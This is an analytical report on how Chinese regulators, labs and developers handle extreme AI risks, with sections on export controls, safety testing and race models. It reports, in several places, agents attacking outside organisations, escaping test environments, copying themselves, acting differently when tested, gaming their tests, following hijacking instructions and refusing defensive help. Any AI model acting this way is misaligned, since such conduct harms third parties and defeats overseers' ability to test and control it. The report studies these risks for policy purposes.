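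The framework is still a poor guide to how much Beijing will spend on preventing a catastrophe. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" in the same paragraph where it proposes research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic risk. Its list of *anquan* risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips, so a risk's presence on the list is little evidence of its importance.

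### How urgent is loss of control?

CAICT addressed the question more directly in a comprehensive safety report. It accepted that AGI could lead to a loss of control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. A disastrous risk can still rank low if it is thought unlikely. The ranking came before the summer of 2026, when American developers reported that their agents had attacked outside organisations, so CAICT might now rank the risk differently.

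CAICT's tests narrowed in 2025, but it has since widened them. In February 2026 it released a second version of its benchmark, which includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, the first results that year were for agents that run on phones and other devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year cover only part of the new benchmark.

TC260's 90-page report on agents is also mostly about immediate problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to Concordia AI. Concordia has joined TC260's new working group on AI safety, so it has little reason to play down the committee's interest in extreme risks. TC260 does recommend limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The committee maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of which it wants to prioritise over the next year or two.

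In September 2026, the warnings came from more senior officials. Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That month, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had also warned about risks from using AI in biology. On 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

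Wang warned about loss of control in the sense that Western safety researchers use. Chen was mainly worried about what foreign models could do to China, a national security concern that would exist even if people kept those models under perfect control. Both warnings could lead to stricter rules on cyberattacks, but only Wang's gives a reason to restrain China's own developers.

### Draft laws that the government hasn't adopted

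Chinese legal scholars have proposed going further than the government. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed changes to its model AI law that would require developers to monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophes, including those caused by loss of control. The requirements would also cover agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have called for emergency procedures and legal accountability for extreme risks. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a much shorter draft in April 2026 that would ban some uses of AI and leave most details to later regulations.

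None of these drafts has legal force, and their influence is doubtful. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a lively academic debate that seems to have little effect on policy, while the Cyberspace Administration refrains from issuing new binding rules and works through TC260. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a general AI law, saying that the time was not right and that such a law would be too rigid. However, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation.

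### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls would ban the export of some of these and require a licence for the others. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. With immediate effect, it also required exporters to register with the commerce ministry before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad. On 20 November the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the controls as proposals and their scope as unsettled.

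The draft contains some of the most specific descriptions of dangerous AI in any Chinese regulatory text. *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, by Colville, who now works at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists the main items. The draft would ban companies from exporting AI with a high success rate at producing malicious code, escaping from test environments and copying itself. It would require a licence for AI that finds software vulnerabilities, because both defenders and attackers use it.

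Companies would also need a licence to export the core technology of frontier models, including their weights. A model would count as a frontier model if it met any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the first threshold, and that only four Chinese models had passed the second. The top-ten condition is much vaguer, since it covers rankings for performance, usage, training efficiency and safety.

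The controls have generous exceptions. They would not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases could get automatic licences. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) explains that foreigners could also continue to use a restricted model over the internet, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the model. The details of automatic licensing will determine whether it is more than a formality for open-weight developers.

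In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson lists among the reasons for the controls the danger that non-state actors could attack critical infrastructure and the need to ensure that AI "remains under human control". ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property. The text of the controls supports both interpretations. A rule against exporting self-replicating AI has little commercial purpose, but the text also includes a rule about top-ten rankings, which has little to do with danger.

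The draft export rules leave an obvious gap in protection against catastrophe, because they would not stop a company from building an AI system that copies itself and escapes from test environments, and running it inside China. If the company lost control of the system, the damage could still spread to other countries.

Even so, the draft may already have affected what developers release. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, found that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced their latest models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The draft is probably not the only reason, because Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in August, two months before the ministries' announcement.

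### Is content control the real purpose?

Colville argues that political control is China's first priority in AI safety. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) from Human Rights in China (HRIC) also describes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI. The approval process for chatbots strongly supports Colville's argument, because the main test that a chatbot must pass before launch puts political content first, while loss of control appears mostly in documents without legal force. A company with a limited safety budget will spend it first on the test that can stop its product from launching.

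Content control explains only part of China's AI regulation. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms control what people read, but they also protect delivery workers. The ban on virtual partners for minors is aimed at emotional harm, and the proposed export ban on self-replicating AI has nothing to do with censorship.

A better explanation is that the Chinese state wants to stop AI from threatening its security and social stability. That aim covers both forbidden political speech and agents that break into government networks. It would also explain why officials pay so much attention to cyberattacks, which could hurt the state soon and directly. On this view, the state's concerns only partly overlap with those of catastrophic-risk researchers. Beijing has good reasons of its own to prevent an agent from attacking a Chinese power grid, but less reason to act early against a danger that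 officials consider remote.

### Could the same tools prevent a catastrophe?

Some researchers hope China could use its existing system against extreme risks. The Cyberspace Administration can already refuse to let a chatbot launch, and developers already test their models and send the agency the results. TC260 could add questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks to its standard without a new law. Developers' quick response to the export draft also suggests they take official signals seriously.

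The tests would need to be much stricter. With a 90% pass mark, a chatbot can pass while answering one question in ten badly. That may be tolerable for political mistakes, which officials can ask the company to correct. But if a model gave dangerous instructions in one attempt out of ten, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of getting them at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

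Loss of control is harder to test for than dangerous answers. A tester can judge a chatbot's answer on its own, but an agent's behaviour may become dangerous only after many steps. TC260 recognises that some models behave differently when they detect a test. A fixed set of questions would probably miss such a model, so the regulator would need long, realistic trials and people who can interpret the results.

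Timing is a bigger problem. The security assessment comes before a public launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a check at launch would have come too late. To cover this kind of accident, Chinese regulators would have to extend the rules to models that companies are still training or use only internally.

Open-weight models pose a further difficulty because nobody can recall them after release. Two legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess open-source models, with stricter treatment for the most capable ones. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that the government may introduce different levels of control. The automatic licences in the export draft could become one way to do this if officials used them to check models as well as record them.

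### What no Chinese rule requires yet

As of late November 2026, no binding Chinese rule appears to require developers, before they use a frontier model internally, to test whether it could escape human control or help someone develop biological weapons. Nor does any rule set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop training. The ethics committees could raise such concerns, but they have no common threshold for rejecting a project.

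The rules also don't require developers to prove that people can stop an agent. The joint policy of May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, but a developer could improve a great deal and still be unable to stop a very capable agent. TC260's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

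China also hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has suggested in the United States. It relies on developers' legal duties, security assessments and outside testing. These can work without permanent monitors, but only if the outside testers see a model early enough and have the authority to delay it.

The mandatory standard for agents could fill some of these gaps. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard would do most to reduce catastrophic risk if it applied to agents that companies use internally and included tests that an agent could fail. In early November the economic planning agency also said it was speeding up work on safety rules for developers.

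## What do Chinese developers and scientists do about extreme risks?

Chinese scientists regularly publish research on extreme risks, and several Chinese developers took new precautions in 2026, mostly against cyberattacks. But the companies publish few results from tests for dangerous capabilities, and most still let anyone download their best models. No binding rule requires such tests, so outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish and what independent testers can find out.

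### Research on frontier safety

Concordia AI has surveyed Chinese AI safety every year since 2023. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or AI for scientific research. It found roughly 130, and the rate rose from six a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 a month in the last six.

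Concordia AI then looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who are usually the senior researchers. If someone was among these authors on at least three papers, Concordia AI counted their team as a key group. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. The October 2023 list had 13, but Concordia AI had since raised its threshold. It dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

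The increase in papers doesn't show that safety gained a larger share of researchers' attention, since research on large models was growing too. The count also leaves out safety research on smaller models, which is partly why it includes so little on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some of the papers are hard to classify as Chinese, because one of the leading groups belonged to Microsoft Research Asia and US-based researchers did some of ByteDance's work.

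Even then, some Chinese researchers were testing for the dangers that worry their Western counterparts. A group at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking and self-awareness, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote test questions about biological harm and cyberattacks. Concordia AI has since published two more editions, the latest in July 2026. That month Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, said that groups in Shanghai build many of the tools for testing frontier models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

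Most of these researchers work for universities, companies or state-backed laboratories, because independent safety organisations in China have almost no money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this more to the rules governing philanthropy than to a lack of wealth or interest. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, but its charity law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants donors to fund services such as education and health care, not to set a political agenda. An embarrassing result could therefore hurt the employers of most Chinese safety researchers.

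### Company promises and a framework with red lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments, which CAICT and China's AI Industry Alliance promote. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models and advance research on frontier safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes a July 2025 update that added a promise to join international discussions of safety. Five more companies had signed by then, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo.

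The update also extended the promise on frontier research to cover preventing risks, but did not define those risks. It dropped an earlier mention of AI agents. CAICT published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to give much insight into any one company.

Many Western developers have published frontier safety frameworks, in which they list dangerous capabilities, explain how they will test for them and say what they will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, also lists 12 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, none of them from a Chinese developer.

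The closest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It covers seven areas:

- hacking
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research by AI systems without human control
- deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

In each area, a "yellow line" gives early warning and a "red line" marks an intolerable danger. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line as usual, with monitoring. If it crosses the yellow line, they should strengthen its safeguards and control its deployment. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend its development or deployment. The laboratory tested 18 leading models and found none beyond a red line. AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety programme, has since released version 1.5.

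The framework puts into practice what the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the 45-degree law, which holds that safety should improve in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Safety and capability have no common unit, so in practice how strict the framework is depends on where the yellow and red lines are. Companies are free to ignore these lines, but Zhou also chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, as AI Safety in China reports, so he is well placed to get similar thresholds into national standards.

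### What companies publish about their tests

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results by launch.

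SemiAnalysis counted specific findings about a named model, such as how often it refused harmful requests, but not general statements that a company had tested its model. It also did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions (Arab48 2026), so a developer that tested one model and released it in six sizes would get credit for only one of the six. The 3.6% figure is therefore a strict measure, and SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare it with.

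The study also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. Companies may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't check them.

Z.ai has been more open than most developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Z.ai and xAI had shared more about how they assess risk, but that disclosures across the industry still fell short. Z.ai and MiniMax had to describe their businesses to investors before listing their shares, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* treats those filings as a new source on how the companies present safety. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models to find weaknesses. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that, according to DeepSeek's own technical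 papers, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) worked on one of its models up to three times as often as on comparable models from other companies.

Some Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions make their models less safe, because a company short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly. That is plausible for agent tests that need a lot of computing power, but it does not explain why companies publish so little about the tests they already run, since publishing a result takes almost none.

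Companies disclose even less about accidents. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked for incidents in Chinese developers' technical papers. He found agents that had used network access their test environments already allowed, and some that had crashed a company's internal systems. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked another organisation. Such incidents may not have happened, or companies may not have disclosed them. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

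Even a company that wants to be open may find it difficult. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already public. It later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

### China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

In Britain and the United States, government institutes test frontier models. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), mainly represents the country abroad and advises the government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that it was set up to test models.

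Sources date the association's launch to February 2025, and Concordia AI places it at that month's AI summit in Paris. Accounts that make the association sound newer may be counting from July 2025, when it held its first major public event. At that event, an official from China's economic planning agency said that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before.

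The association is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government didn't have to choose one of them to lead. Its best-known members are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council. China's new international AI organisation hasn't clearly replaced the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance, although Geopolitechs expected in 2025 that it would. The new organisation's early plans are mostly about training and infrastructure for developing countries, and the association was still active at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

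The Shanghai AI Laboratory has more of the skills needed for testing, because it trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform. But Triolo saw little public evidence that the lab can demand to see a company's model before release. It also develops models that compete with the ones it would judge.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to test models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers. The platform covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for how well it performs dangerous tasks or related ones, and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a risk index, which is high for capable models with weak safeguards.

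The first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers the third quarter of 2025.

| What the test measures | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | CyberSecEval2 | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year |
| Solving hacking challenges | CyBench | Top score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | BioLP-Bench | Four models beat human experts |
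| Refusing harmful biology requests | SOSBench-Bio | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Refusing harmful chemistry requests | SOSBench-Chem | 30% of models refused more than 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | StrongReject | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| Honesty | MASK | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

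Over the year, the highest risk index rose by 17% in chemistry, 31% in hacking, 38% in biology and 50% in loss of control. These figures track the riskiest model released so far, so they cannot fall, even if most new models are safer than the old ones. The results for individual developers are more informative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low risk in all four areas, and this result is more credible because a Beijing organisation has little reason to flatter American companies. DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models became riskier and then safer in every area except loss of control, while the biological risk of Tencent's models rose steeply.

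The weakest part of the platform is its measure of loss of control, which tests whether models are honest. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But an honesty test can't show whether an agent would resist being shut down or break out of a test environment, the behaviors that officials and researchers came to fear in 2026.

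According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI found in its report on the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with 17% to 50% in the first report, and that several models had passed a key threshold. If the new version uses different tests or a different formula, that may explain some of the jump. The platform also covers American models, so a higher maximum index does not necessarily mean that Chinese models have become more dangerous.

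### How other testers rate Chinese models

CAICT has run some of the most detailed Chinese tests of misuse. In 2025 it assessed 15 open-weight coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards.

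In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Jeffrey Ding corrects his earlier view that CAICT's safety benchmark had shrunk to testing little more than hallucination. He had missed these coding assessments. He also points out that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so customers can't avoid the worst models and the companies that made them face little embarrassment. Companies volunteer for the tests and can earn a certificate.

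CAICT's work also has a large gap. In July 2025 its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned publicly that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The institute's 58-page safety report that November did not discuss those weapons.

American assessments are harsher, which will make some readers distrust them. In his June 2026 report, funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Remler examined models from seven Chinese developers and concluded that the models could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. The report also claims that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

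That figure appears to come from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from May 2025, followed those instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running on the American models. The test measured how easily an outsider could hijack an agent, not whether DeepSeek's models obey Beijing or try to escape human control. By the time Remler wrote, the model was a year old and DeepSeek had released V4, so he should not have applied the result to DeepSeek's agents in general.

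Later evidence still suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute got past DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking requests simply by asking again. The Chinese, British and American testers used different methods but all found that many Chinese models do too little to prevent misuse.

### The dispute over open weights

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its capability score is a better guide than its risk index to what a determined attacker could do with it.

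Downloads of Chinese open-weight models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Remler also fears dependence on China, since Chinese models could carry security flaws and party ideology into other countries' systems.

Supporters of open weights have an unusually good example from July 2026, when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an attack by OpenAI's agents because a closed American model had refused to help, as Kristy Loke recounts in Graylin and colleagues. Open weights also help with oversight, since testers can study a downloaded model without the developer's permission. Some fears about Chinese models are more about where they run. In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues that what matters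 is "who owns and operates" the server. Her point addresses the fear that data will end up in China, but a terrorist could still run the model on his own computer.

The two sides often have different models in mind. For a model that adds little to what people can already do, the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the risks. The case for open weights is much weaker for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because of its abilities. Some estimates in July put a Chinese equivalent as little as four months away, though British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest it will take longer. If a Chinese company released such a model openly, defenders would have had only the time since Mythos appeared to fix the flaws the new model could find.

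Beijing has not settled whether to restrict open-weight models. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as open weights. The next day, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for monitoring and early-warning systems. Colville notes that Xi's phrase, "open source and openness", is a broad political slogan that does not commit the government to keeping any particular model open. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster argues that officials could have stopped Kimi K3's release and evidently did not consider it too risky. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks a major security incident could change officials' minds. She expects that Beijing would then restrict releases without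 telling other countries what had happened.

### Do safety concerns change what companies release?

A few Chinese developers have probably acted out of concern about extreme risks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot was among the companies that made their latest models less useful for cyberattacks. In October, AI Safety in China also reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their tests. These steps take time or money, or make a product less useful to some customers, so they are better evidence of concern than signing a list of commitments.

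But most of them deal with hacking, which Chinese officials had been warning about for months and which the draft export controls single out. In July 2026 Graylin found that the leading developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. If so, companies are responding mainly to what they expect the government to require, and only indirectly to scientists' warnings. This would also explain why Concordia AI found progress on misuse but none on loss of control, which no binding rule yet requires companies to test for.

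Business and politics influence releases at least as much. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed, which other developers told Graylin was a commercial decision. Two days after Xi's speech, it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. No Chinese developer appears to have cited a dangerous-capability test as its reason for permanently withholding a model's weights. GLM-5.3 comes closest, but Z.ai published its weights in August.

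## Does rivalry between the United States and China make a catastrophe more likely?

Rivalry between the United States and China could make a catastrophe more likely in two ways. Developers and governments that fear losing may be less careful about safety, and an AI system may then cause a disaster that nobody intended. The rivalry may also lead to a war in which the two countries use weapons of mass destruction. Researchers have modelled the first danger in detail but have little direct evidence of it from AI development. They have centuries of evidence about the second, though nearly all of it predates AI.

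### A race with one winner

Some Chinese developers say that a shortage of computing power makes them test their models less thoroughly. A developer in a race might choose to test less to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes when a developer would benefit from doing this. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions.

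| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability; the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

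Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick.

Suppose two teams have full enmity (*e* = 1), µ is 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or about 0.0067. Each extra win is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.0067*s*. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.75, so both teams choose 0.75, and the chance of a disaster is 25%.

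If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the best safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which in this example is *c*/2. Weak teams cut their precautions most, because a team bears the extra risk only if it wins, and a weak team rarely wins. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses only 0.75, so everyone else takes fewer precautions than before. The chance of a disaster rises to 50%.

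If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the result depends on the stronger team's lead, ∆. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than ∆ below the leader's. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety level far enough that its rival would rather lose than take so much risk. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of ∆/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of a disaster is 52%.

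Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If they know nothing, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25%. If each knows only its own capability, they choose 0.6 and 0.45, the stronger team wins, and the risk is 40%. If they know everything, the leader, which is only 0.3 ahead, chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70%. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.2, the leader would be 1.0 ahead and could choose complete safety. Full knowledge therefore raises the risk in a close race but lowers it when one team is far ahead. In this example, the added risk from close races outweighs the reduction from lopsided ones.

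Less enmity and fewer teams both help. With µ still at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk than for estimating its size, because nobody knows what value of µ would describe AI. With two teams that know nothing, the risk falls to zero once µ reaches 2 and approaches certainty as µ approaches zero. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were close to knowing nothing, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now see one another's benchmark scores within days of a release. People who measure the gap between Chinese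 and American AI add to this information, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model could increase the risk if they found a close race and reduce it if they found a wide gap.

### Races between states, and races that last

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced the teams with states that compete to introduce a powerful military technology. They also varied how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information has two opposing effects, as it did for the two teams. States compete less if they discover they are far apart in the race, but have more reason to cut corners if they discover they are close.

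*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by GovAI, concludes that the follower, the state that is behind, won't use a risky technology before catching up if the two states are only moderately hostile or if the follower is not very capable. That restraint is least certain when the follower is capable and the hostility is intense. China is a capable follower, so the hostility between the two governments matters a great deal.

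In all these models, a race ends when somebody wins or deploys the technology. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two companies adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both companies' profits is impossible while the leading company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time, and it becomes more likely the further the AI gets ahead of safety research.

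Both companies do better by keeping to the safe pace than by racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, expressed as one constant rate, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both companies race. Suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and that safety research advances at half of full speed. The companies would then gain from mutual restraint only if the disaster rate was at least 10% a year. That is an alarming amount of risk to tolerate, but these companies care only about their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would restrain themselves at a lower level of risk.

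Of racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, so two companies with identical interests might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a new system, it can build up a large lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem. When the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if its rival does. But if they can't observe each other well, each keeps going and waits for the other to give up first.

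This is compatible with the 2013 result that information is dangerous, because the two findings concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how capable its rival is and then makes one choice about safety. In the later models, a company watches what its rival does and can respond. It may be dangerous for a company to know that a competitor is close behind, but the company can slow down more easily if it knows that the competitor has actually done so.

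### How well do the models fit the real rivalry?

Their biggest simplification is to assume that somebody wins. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, competition in AI has no finish line, and knowledge about AI leaks so easily that rivals soon copy it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a similar argument that if American companies built superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably follow closely, so the United States might lose its monopoly as it did with the atomic bomb. This is plausible, since China is four to nine months behind by most estimates. The main counterargument is that a lead of a few months could be enough to win if AI became able to improve itself very quickly.

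A race without a winner gives developers less reason to take risks, which should make each of them safer. But the total risk may not fall, because more than one developer can cause a catastrophe, whereas in the 2013 model only the winner's AI is dangerous. If two developers each build an AI system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

Another assumption in the models is that safety work slows development, which is only partly true. A company that wants to sell an AI agent needs it to follow instructions, so some research on controlling AI also helps the company sell its product. But tests for rare but catastrophic behaviour take time, and most customers will never notice the benefit. If competition reduces any safety work, it will probably reduce these tests and long periods of testing before a company uses a new AI model internally.

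It is also hard to decide who the racers are. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The two races put pressure on different people. For a leading American company, the closest competitor is usually another American company. In the version of the 2013 model where everyone knows everything, only the gap between first and second place affects the winner's precautions. If the best Chinese company were in fifth place, the model implies that American companies would cut corners just as much as if China had no AI industry.

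Rivalry with China probably matters more through its effect on the American government than through any direct pressure on American engineers to skip tests. A government could make all its companies take the same precautions, which would remove much of the pressure they put on one another. But it will be less willing to do so if it thinks a foreign rival will use the delay to overtake them.

### Is there evidence that rivalry lowers safety effort?

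The most direct test is a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and asked them to choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

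Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not behave more safely than players facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would play unsafe were roughly 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just done so.

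The finding in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but in the statistical analysis this effect appeared when both players had just played safe, and it was significant in only one of the two main versions. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. A setback in the experiment also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The experiment is modest evidence that corner-cutting spreads from one competitor to another, but it provides little support for the idea that the country that is behind will be the reckless one.

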